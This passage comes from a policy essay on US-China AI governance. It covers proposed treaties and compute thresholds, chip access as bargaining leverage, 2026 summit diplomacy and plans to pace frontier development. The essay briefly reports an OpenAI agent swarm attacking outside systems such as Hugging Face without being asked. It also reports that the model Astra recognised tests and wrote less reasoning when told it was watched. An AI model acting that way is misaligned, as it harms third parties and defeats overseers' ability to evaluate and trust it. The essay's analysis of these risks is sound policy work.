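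Neither proposal requires China to join at the start. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Belfield expects US allies to set up the agency without China, although the Secure Chips Agreement would give China a way to buy advanced chips again. To join later, China would have to accept rules that its rivals had written, and it would have less reason to do so as its own chips improved.

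Countries friendly to the United States might also object. Belfield expects resentment from large chip importers that lack effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it allows only some countries to have a dangerous technology.

### An agreement that begins with Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead from the start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months,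 and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Developers could do smaller runs freely. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

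Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site within 120 days. At the speed assumed in the first section, 16 chips would need about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so small clusters pose little danger at first. But by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes almost 4,000 today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable.

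An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each member could veto decisions by the technical body that managed monitoring. Other countries that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment and could face sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt its project.

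Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would object to it joining the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

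| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and democratic allies | Main chip-supplying states | United States and China |
| Other members | Most states that accept the terms; China uncertain | States that comply with the safeguards; a possible path for China | As many states as possible |
| Threshold | Dangerous capabilities in tests | $10^{26}$ operations, rising over time | Approval above $10^{22}$ operations, ban above $10^{24}$ |
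| Who checks | International experts and fellow members | International AI Agency | Both governments and a joint technical body |
| Inducements | Chips, subsidised models, cash | Advanced chips | Security, supervised use of AI chips, restraint by rivals |
| Penalties | Expulsion, loss of frontier hardware and software | Loss of advanced chips until the country complies | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption |
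| Role of chip supply | Lets members exclude states that do not comply | Main reward and main penalty | Makes chips traceable and keeps them from outsiders |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses chips mainly to control third countries. China would gain more from the agreement than from chip sales, because American developers would stop advancing and Chinese inspectors could block many of their smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

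The two founding members would be hard to punish because a council that acts by consensus cannot easily act against one of its own members. Each government would have to rely on its own intelligence and countermeasures. Withholding chips would also work too slowly. A cluster of 16,000 chips can pass $10^{24}$ operations in less than two days and train the model from the first section in about 65 days. If everyone else had stopped, the violator could take the lead with the chips it already had. Losing access to new chips is a stronger threat while the competition continues, as it would under O'Keefe's and Belfield's agreements.

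### Leverage as a middle course

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguishes three strategies for American AI exports: control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models among close allies. They tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, so they think even a short delay for rivals is worthwhile. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and quickly, before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. They often expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that a brief lead matters much.

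Under a leverage strategy, the United States would sell chips only in return for concessions negotiated country by country. O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, would ask only for measures related to AI, such as incident reports, chip registries and better protection of model weights. Others would also ask for trade terms or military bases, for example. Each extra demand leaves less bargaining power for the rest, so a government that wants a strong AI agreement should not also use chip access to seek unrelated concessions such as soybean sales.

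Winter-Levy was writing mainly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates are the best example of leverage working. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology before Microsoft could ship equipment for their partnership. This suggests that chip access can win a substantial concession from a country with no advanced chip industry of its own. It is weaker evidence about China, which has such an industry and sees AI as central to its security.

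Negotiators can also misjudge how much their chips are worth. If the United States asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions. If it asks for too much, it may lose the deal and drive the buyer to a Chinese supplier. It could recover from either mistake more easily with a small customer than with China.

### What access is worth to Beijing

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, summarises when William Norris of Texas A&M University expects economic leverage to work. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does. The target must have no other comparable supplier, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. No amount of economic pressure will make a government give up something it considers vital to its survival.

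Chip access only partly meets these conditions. The United States can do without chip sales to China more easily than Chinese developers can do without American chips, but it also needs Chinese minerals. Huawei still produces far too little compute to replace Nvidia. However, Chinese developers can replace some of the missing supply through smugglers and foreign data centres without agreeing to any restraint.

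A simple calculation shows how these alternatives affect the offer. Suppose China would have $D$ units of compute without an agreement and the agreement would add $A$. China's compute would then grow by a factor of

$$\frac{D + A}{D} = 1 + \frac{A}{D}$$

A fixed number of chips is therefore worth less as $D$ grows, whether the growth comes from Huawei or from smugglers.

Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much chip access would add to Chinese compute. If American compute in 2027 is 100 units, Chinese firms would have about 14 units with legal access and 8 under strict enforcement of export controls, so access would multiply their compute by 1.7. In 2030, access would multiply it by 3.4 if Chinese chip production grew slowly and by about 1.7 if it grew fast. On these figures, the offer would not lose value before 2030, because the amount of American compute on offer would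 also grow. This makes bargaining power a weaker reason to hurry. But the Chinese government would judge the offer by its own forecasts, which may be more optimistic about Chinese chips.

The value of the offer also depends heavily on enforcement. Without tougher action against smuggling and unregulated rentals, Rhodium expects Chinese firms to have a sixth of American compute in 2027, or about 17 units. That is slightly more than they would have with legal access and a crackdown on illegal access. Washington cannot expect Beijing to make concessions in return for compute that Chinese firms can get without an agreement.

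As calculated earlier, a factor of 1.7 is worth about two and a half months to China, and a factor of 3.4 about six. Those gains could plausibly persuade China to agree to incident reports or shared safety tests, but they look small compared with a halt in AI development that might last decades. The chips would also become less useful to China as Washington asked for tighter limits on training, since under a strict limit Chinese developers could use them for little more than running existing models.

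Beijing's main reason to accept strict limits would be that they also applied to American companies. The best American models are perhaps seven to nine months ahead of China's, and a halt on both sides would at least keep that lead from growing. It would also reduce the risk of a disaster that harmed both countries. Chip access could make such an agreement more attractive, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

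In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, without any known exchange of chips, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrade proposes building on this shared interest with common tests for dangerous capabilities and agreed limits on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval. The 2024 agreement was narrow, brief and non-binding, so it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept more demanding limits without an offer of chips.

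### Whether to ease controls before a deal

Some supporters of export controls argue that Washington should loosen them only in return for an agreement. If China gained equal access to compute first, it would be better able to race and would have less reason to accept a pause. They add that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, so lifting them would give up the US advantage without restoring Beijing's trust.

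Critics reply that an agreement requires trust as well as leverage, and that the United States lacks trust much more than it lacks leverage. Partly reversing a hostile policy may not undo the harm it caused, but it can still be better than continuing the policy. Critics also point out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration was trying to negotiate a pause when it restricted chip sales. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar dispute over who should give up what first when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

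The H200 sales are a partial test of whether easing chip controls first helps bring about an agreement. Washington approved the sales without asking for any limits on AI, and Beijing responded by restricting imports. The two countries set up an AI dialogue nine months later, but it was part of a broader truce, so the sales may have had nothing to do with it. Keeping the controls until China agrees to limits has not had a fair test either, because Washington has never publicly offered to lift them in return for specific limits on AI.

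Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more basic objection that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and countries benefit from using AI as well as from building the best model. Chatham House would add limits on training compute, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on how people can use the models.

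Smuggling weakens the offer, as the calculation above shows. The argument that better algorithms also weaken it is less convincing, because a developer that can do more with each chip can usually do even more with additional chips. Chatham House cites DeepSeek's efficient models but accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute. The steep rise in Chinese prices for H200 servers also suggests that chips are still valuable. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for penalties, since they let a country that has lost access do more with the chips it has.

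Chatham House also criticises Washington's inconsistency, mainly because of its effect on allies. It matters at least as much to Beijing. Suppose an agreement promises five years of chips, but Beijing sees a one-in-three chance each year that Washington will stop the supply before that year's deliveries. The expected supply is then

$$\frac{2}{3} + \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

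The Chinese government would value the promise of five years of chip access at less than two years of actual access. A president's personal assurance would probably not raise that estimate much, because American policy reversed so often between 2025 and 2026. Legislation might, because a later president could not repeal it alone.

The case for keeping chip access as a bargaining tool is stronger than the case for easing the controls unconditionally, provided that Washington makes an offer. The first offer could be small and reversible, such as a fixed amount of rented compute in return for information about large data centres. Each side would then learn whether the other kept its word before giving up much.

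### What diplomacy produced in 2026

Chinese officials tried to make a similar trade at talks in Geneva in May 2024, tying progress on AI safety to the removal of American export controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times. Washington instead tightened its controls that December. The American account leaves unclear whether the Chinese demand was a genuine offer or a way to avoid discussing safety.

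By September 2026, when Trump received Xi in Washington, both governments had separated chip access from their negotiations over AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the United States had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. The controls did not come up in the AI talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng either. Those talks produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the summit launched a dialogue on AI risks. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

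Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Beijing's relative silence about the controls to its growing confidence in Chinese chips. If he is right, chip access has become less valuable to Beijing since 2024. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks domestic politics also played a part, because neither government wants to be seen making a concession. An open exchange of chips for restraint would therefore be awkward for both.

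Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on basic safety measures for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account mentions neither chips nor such an agreement, so it is unclear whether the leaders agreed to anything specific.

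Chinese scholars also asked for American concessions without offering to limit AI in exchange. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think-tank, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the friction its new rule had caused. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. Chinese negotiators may be more flexible in private than these public statements suggest.

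Washington had also used some of its leverage for other purposes. Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new export control as a breach of the October 2025 truce, in which Beijing suspended its newest controls on minerals. Beijing would therefore see an American promise to add no more controls as something it had already received in exchange for that suspension. Trump also made future access less valuable as an offer. He told Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones were available, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Beijing believes him, an agreement offering Blackwell chips now would only bring the sales forward by two or three years.

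Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test improved US-China relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that progress would be easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chip controls.

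## Spending a lead on safety work

If American developers were far enough ahead, they could slow down without Beijing's consent. The strategy is to keep Chinese developers short of chips, let the American lead grow, and then use part of it to slow down at the stage when AI is most dangerous. This would give safety researchers extra time before anyone else reached that stage.

### From a safety margin to pacing

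Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for spending a lead on safety work in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress would become extremely fast. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work at that point, but a lead of a month or two would not. He worried most about theft and urged laboratories to protect their research secrets and model weights.

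Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) relies more on chips and describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety measures, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. The paper explains why a long lead would make caution easier but has no plan for slowing down.

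The upper end of Anthropic's range looks very ambitious. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the formula for converting a compute gap into months implies that a 12-month lead needs a 13-fold gap and a 24-month lead needs a 169-fold gap ($13^2$), even if Chinese developers copy nothing. The compute gap between the leading laboratories is about 16-fold, so stopping fast-following might be enough for a 12-month lead. But the largest gap in Rhodium Group's scenarios is 17-fold, far less than a 24-month lead needs. Anthropic argues that compute also helps laboratories find better algorithms, so the lead compounds. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

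In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded in August with a plan that includes extending the lead and using it. It thinks that, in the best case, better chip controls and defences against distillation could extend the lead to more than two years. Companies could then move compute from automated AI research to security and alignment (making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend).

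Under the institute's version of pacing, the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If companies crossed one of these thresholds, they would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, defences against misuse, or new uses of existing models. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to slow down sooner. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, were that AI was already speeding up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like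 access, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with China.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed in November and outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and still wanted strict export controls.

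### How much time a lead can buy

Let $L$ be the lead in months of normal progress. Suppose that the leader slows to a fraction $s$ of its normal speed and the follower doesn't slow at all. Each month the follower closes the gap by $1-s$ months of progress, so it draws level after

$$T = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. The leader makes $sT$ months of progress in that time, so the extra time it gains is $T - sT = L$. With a seven-month lead and half speed, parity comes after 14 months. The leader makes seven months' progress in those 14 months and gains the other seven for safety work. If it stops completely, it also gains seven months, but parity comes sooner.

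The leader gains more time if the follower depends on its work. Let $d$ be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. When the leader slows to $s$, the follower slows to $1 - d(1-s)$, and the gap closes by only $(1-d)(1-s)$ a month. The time gained is then

$$\frac{L}{1-d}$$

When $d$ is one half, a seven-month lead buys 14 months.

| Leader's speed | Months to parity if the follower is independent | Months to parity if half its progress depends on the leader |
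|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 | 14 |
| Half speed | 14 | 28 |
| Three-quarter speed | 28 | 56 |
| **Time gained in every case** | **7** | **14** |

One half is a reasonable first guess for $d$ because it turns a 6.5-month lead into 13 months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead without fast-following. But it may be too optimistic for the leader, since Chinese developers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released.

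The formula also assumes one leader and one follower, steady speeds and a constant $d$. In practice $d$ may change as the lead shrinks, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and its speed depends more on its own researchers and chips. If they can make up for having less to copy, the follower will catch up sooner than the formula predicts; otherwise it may get stuck just behind the leader.

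Amodei believes that an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. To get 12 months from a seven-month lead, $d$ would have to be about 0.4, and to get 24 months, about 0.7. In both cases, American developers would have no lead left at the end. If they wanted to keep two months of their lead, $d$ would have to be about 0.6 for 12 months or 0.8 for 24. The present lead might therefore be long enough for one extra year of research, but probably not for two.

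The formula gives the same number of months no matter when the leader slows down, but months spent later are probably more useful. Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from systems that act on their own and sometimes deceive people.

Waiting to spend a lead is risky because faster progress shortens the lead, measured in months. If AI researchers doubled the rate of progress, a leader that saved its whole lead for the most dangerous stage could lose half of it, unless its extra chips also let it progress faster than its rival.

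### Limits on inputs and delays in release

Actual rules for a slowdown would restrict particular activities, but the formula represents only a change of speed. In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined how two kinds of rule would affect Chinese developers.

The first would limit what companies put into development, such as the compute they use or how much AI research they delegate to AI. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

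As a rough estimate from the conversion formula, American laboratories would fall back by a little over three months if they gave up half their compute, and by about 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters. These would be one-time losses, provided that their compute then grew as fast as before. If half of China's progress depends on American work, Chinese models would also arrive later, and the lead would shrink by only about 1.6 months in the first case and three in the second. The actual losses would probably be larger, because laboratories with fewer chips also run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements.

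It is harder to estimate how much progress a company would lose by limiting automated research. 80,000 Hours reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If so, a complete ban would remove three-quarters of the company's research days, although an agent's day of work is probably not worth the same as a researcher's.

The second kind of rule would let laboratories keep developing models but require longer safety tests before release. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. But Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably last and might widen.

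Suppose American companies delay every release by six months, and half of China's progress depends on those releases. Chinese models then arrive three months later. The American lead in publicly released models falls from seven months to four, but the lead of the best models inside American laboratories, which ChinaTalk estimates at nine months, rises to 12. A politician who looked only at public rankings would think the delay was letting China catch up.

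A release delay does little about accidents inside a laboratory, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also gives the company sole use of its best models for longer. The Institute for Progress warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. A waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own research would address the internal risk more directly.

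Both kinds of rule would cost American companies revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese competitors would gain all of the lost business. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also concludes that the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead, but bases this on the number of chips. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute. As AI does more of the research, the country with more chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments. American developers that slowed down would still own those chips and could speed up again if China came too close.

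Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. By the conversion formula, that is a lead of less than four months. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, but it would have to overcome the rivalry between its companies. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed or the United States lost its lead by accident.

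The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses less on cost than on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It defines pacing as moderating when a jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability, so developers could move quickly below that level and slowly above it. In the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the newer work suggests that starting domestically may be better. ChinaTalk also credits Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment with working out how the United States might pace AI development.

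### Competition among American companies

An American company that slows down has to consider domestic rivals as well as Chinese ones. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. If it stops alone, the rival catches up in two months and carries on, so the pause delays frontier progress by at most two months. The company can't use the other five months of the national lead unless its rival slows down too.

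OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours points out. A company that pauses alone will also fall further behind as AI research is automated. At present, a month's pause sets a company back about a month. If its competitor had fully automated AI research, the competitor might make several months' progress, at today's pace, in that time. The strategy therefore reserves voluntary restraint for the stage when it would set a company back most.

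AI companies have shown some voluntary restraint. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But selected partners got the model in April, and Anthropic had it throughout, so the delay reduced the company's sales more than it slowed its capabilities.

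Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that all frontier companies needed to pace development predictably and verifiably instead of making ad hoc decisions. Amodei thinks regulation of all American frontier companies would work best, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. Some agreements between competitors to slow down would be legally difficult without government support.

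The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect the large companies already at the frontier. Expensive audits could keep small developers out, though a law could exempt companies that use less than a certain amount of compute. The existing leaders' advantage is harder to remove, because if every company slows by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. That may be why the leading companies can support the idea, but it doesn't make the extra time less useful for safety.

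According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Without his support or a law, each company can use only the lead it has over its nearest rival that won't slow down.

### Anthropic's delays and the proposed waiting period

In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps the company was taking alone. For its next model, it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei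 wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But if another American company is less than six weeks behind and doesn't slow down, the delay sets the frontier back by less than six weeks and may not affect the national lead.

The waiting period is more interesting as a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which each new model helps to build the next. If training eventually took almost no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. The Institute for Progress worries about large jumps in capability every week or even every day. The legal minimum would prevent jumps that frequent, but it would not limit the size of each one.

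Waiting would slow a developer less today, because models still take months to develop. If a generation takes four months and the whole wait is added to that, a 14-day wait would cut the developer's speed to about 90 per cent of normal, a 60-day wait to about two-thirds, and a 90-day wait to 57 per cent. An independent follower seven months behind would catch up after about 21 months under the 60-day legal limit, or 16 months under the 90-day one. The real slowdown would be milder, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

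Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is openly sceptical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company can check when pretraining was originally due to start or when it actually starts. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and false statements there carry legal risks. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A technique for training models more reliably may also make them more capable, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety or capabilities research.

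Embedded evaluators could check such decisions if they had enough access. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is large enough to allow much more caution than Amodei proposes, says laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

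### What the extra time is for

There is a strong case for spending the first months on protecting model weights, because theft could end the lead immediately. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by well-resourced states. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, it would erase a gap of months in model capability, although it would still have fewer chips to run the model. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. These figures don't show whether its weights are now safe from a government.

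Developers also need better tests. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so good behaviour in those tests was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. To solve this problem, researchers would have to use the extra time to find methods that a model can't recognise or evade, rather than run the same tests for a few more weeks.

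Alignment is the hardest use of a lead to plan for, because nobody knows how many months it will take. If existing methods are nearly good enough, seven months could make a large difference. If the problem needs a scientific breakthrough, the leader might use up its whole lead and still be unable to control a dangerous system when its rivals catch up. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if necessary, but that helps only if the company has a standard for deciding when the work is done.

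A lead can also give defenders time even if development doesn't slow. In August the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defences. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is the best concrete example of using a lead to improve safety, although it involves a kind of problem that programmers already know how to fix.

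### Whether developers would slow down when the time came

A country with a large lead may prefer to extend it. Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 gives some reason to expect this, because the American lead is still growing in it and attracts allies, customers and talented researchers who help it grow further. Anthropic hopes that a large lead would also make China more willing to cooperate on safety, but it doesn't say how large the lead would have to be before the United States stopped extending it and started spending it on safety work.

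Officials can argue for haste with almost any size of lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. With a two-year lead, officials could no longer say that China was close behind, but they could say that the United States was near a decisive advantage and should not stop now.

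Chinese observers already suspect that American calls to slow down serve American dominance. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The proposal does combine slower development with strict export controls. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China responded with a much larger state programme, it might shorten the lead before American developers had used any of it.

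The record so far only partly supports the objection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up weeks or months for safety, so companies sometimes spend a lead. But they chose how much time to give up and kept releasing other products. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, after deciding to delay pretraining but before Amodei announced the delay.

The objection would be weaker if the government decided in advance when to slow down and by how much. A law could require longer waits once AI systems reached a certain level in automated research, and let evaluators confirm when a company's systems had reached it. The Institute for Progress's conditional plan would allow such a rule, but it leaves the thresholds for later analysis. Until someone sets them, a plan like this commits the United States to extending its lead but not to spending it on safety work.

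## Why a closing window can argue for agreement or for racing

A government that expects its lead to shrink can bargain while it still has something to offer. It can also race, which here means developing AI as fast as possible to secure a lasting advantage.

### The case for racing

If Beijing expects its own chips to improve, it has little reason to accept demanding terms this year. It can open talks, ask for chips as a sign of good faith and negotiate slowly while Huawei and SMIC expand. If it does sign, it will want easier terms as soon as it can build frontier models without American hardware. Washington would then have held back its developers in return for a promise Beijing no longer had a reason to keep.

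Amodei made a similar point when he spoke to ChinaTalk in February 2025, describing relations between the United States and China as a "Hobbesian international anarchy". A law can bind every American developer, but no authority governs both countries. He expected them to race by default, and he thought the evidence of danger was then far too weak to make either one pause or give up the technology. He guessed that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, which he considered worth having.

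Time is another obstacle to arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic says that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Harack and colleagues think states need about five years of serious effort before they can verify compliance with such rules, which would be too late if AI can build its own successors in two years.

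The Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank, applies the argument to markets in *The Closing Window to Win* (2025). It expects Chinese firms eventually to build a complete chip supply chain, sell AI data centres around the world and use the revenue and data to out-innovate American companies. It believes export controls have bought time, and it wants the United States to use that time to "run faster" and get American chips, models and applications adopted abroad first. Customers who have built on American technology find it expensive to switch, so their business could outlast the lead in chips. The foundation wrote this soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Production estimates from 2026 suggest that Chinese chips will take longer to reach world markets in large numbers, which makes the plan less urgent, but the reasoning still holds.

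### The case for agreeing early

If China will be stronger later, Washington will never get better terms than it can get now. The American position weakens each year whether or not talks are under way, so stalling by Beijing is a reason to make an offer sooner.

The other argument for an early agreement is that both governments are losing the means to control AI, whoever is ahead. Barnett points out that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods of distributed training, which spreads one training run across many small sites. Restrictions on research would be easiest to enforce while fairly few people can advance the frontier, and much harder once AI systems do the research. Negotiations may also become more complicated. The United States and China could build an agreement now and bring in their allies, but more governments will have to consent if more countries develop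 frontier AI or allies drift away.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) treats the difficulty of verification as a reason to start early. Ryan criticises Amodei's earlier proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and withhold them from adversaries. He argues that an AI system that escaped its developers' control would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival countries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed for rivals as well as friends.

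Ryan's other precedent is less encouraging. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan concludes that governments should invest in designing verification, but the episode also shows that ten years of work can produce nothing if a major power refuses to be inspected.

Some proposals ask for much less than a treaty. Before the September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing down together. They could begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. The Institute for Progress would use the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. It would also strengthen chip controls, so Washington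 could keep its leverage until it knew whether the talks were working.

Even good terms reached today would help only to the extent that Beijing has reasons to keep them later, and early diplomacy alone does not provide those reasons.

### A two-period example of the commitment problem

Political scientists have studied this difficulty as a cause of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and gives two reasons why rational leaders fail to reach them. One is that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the terms once it has grown stronger.

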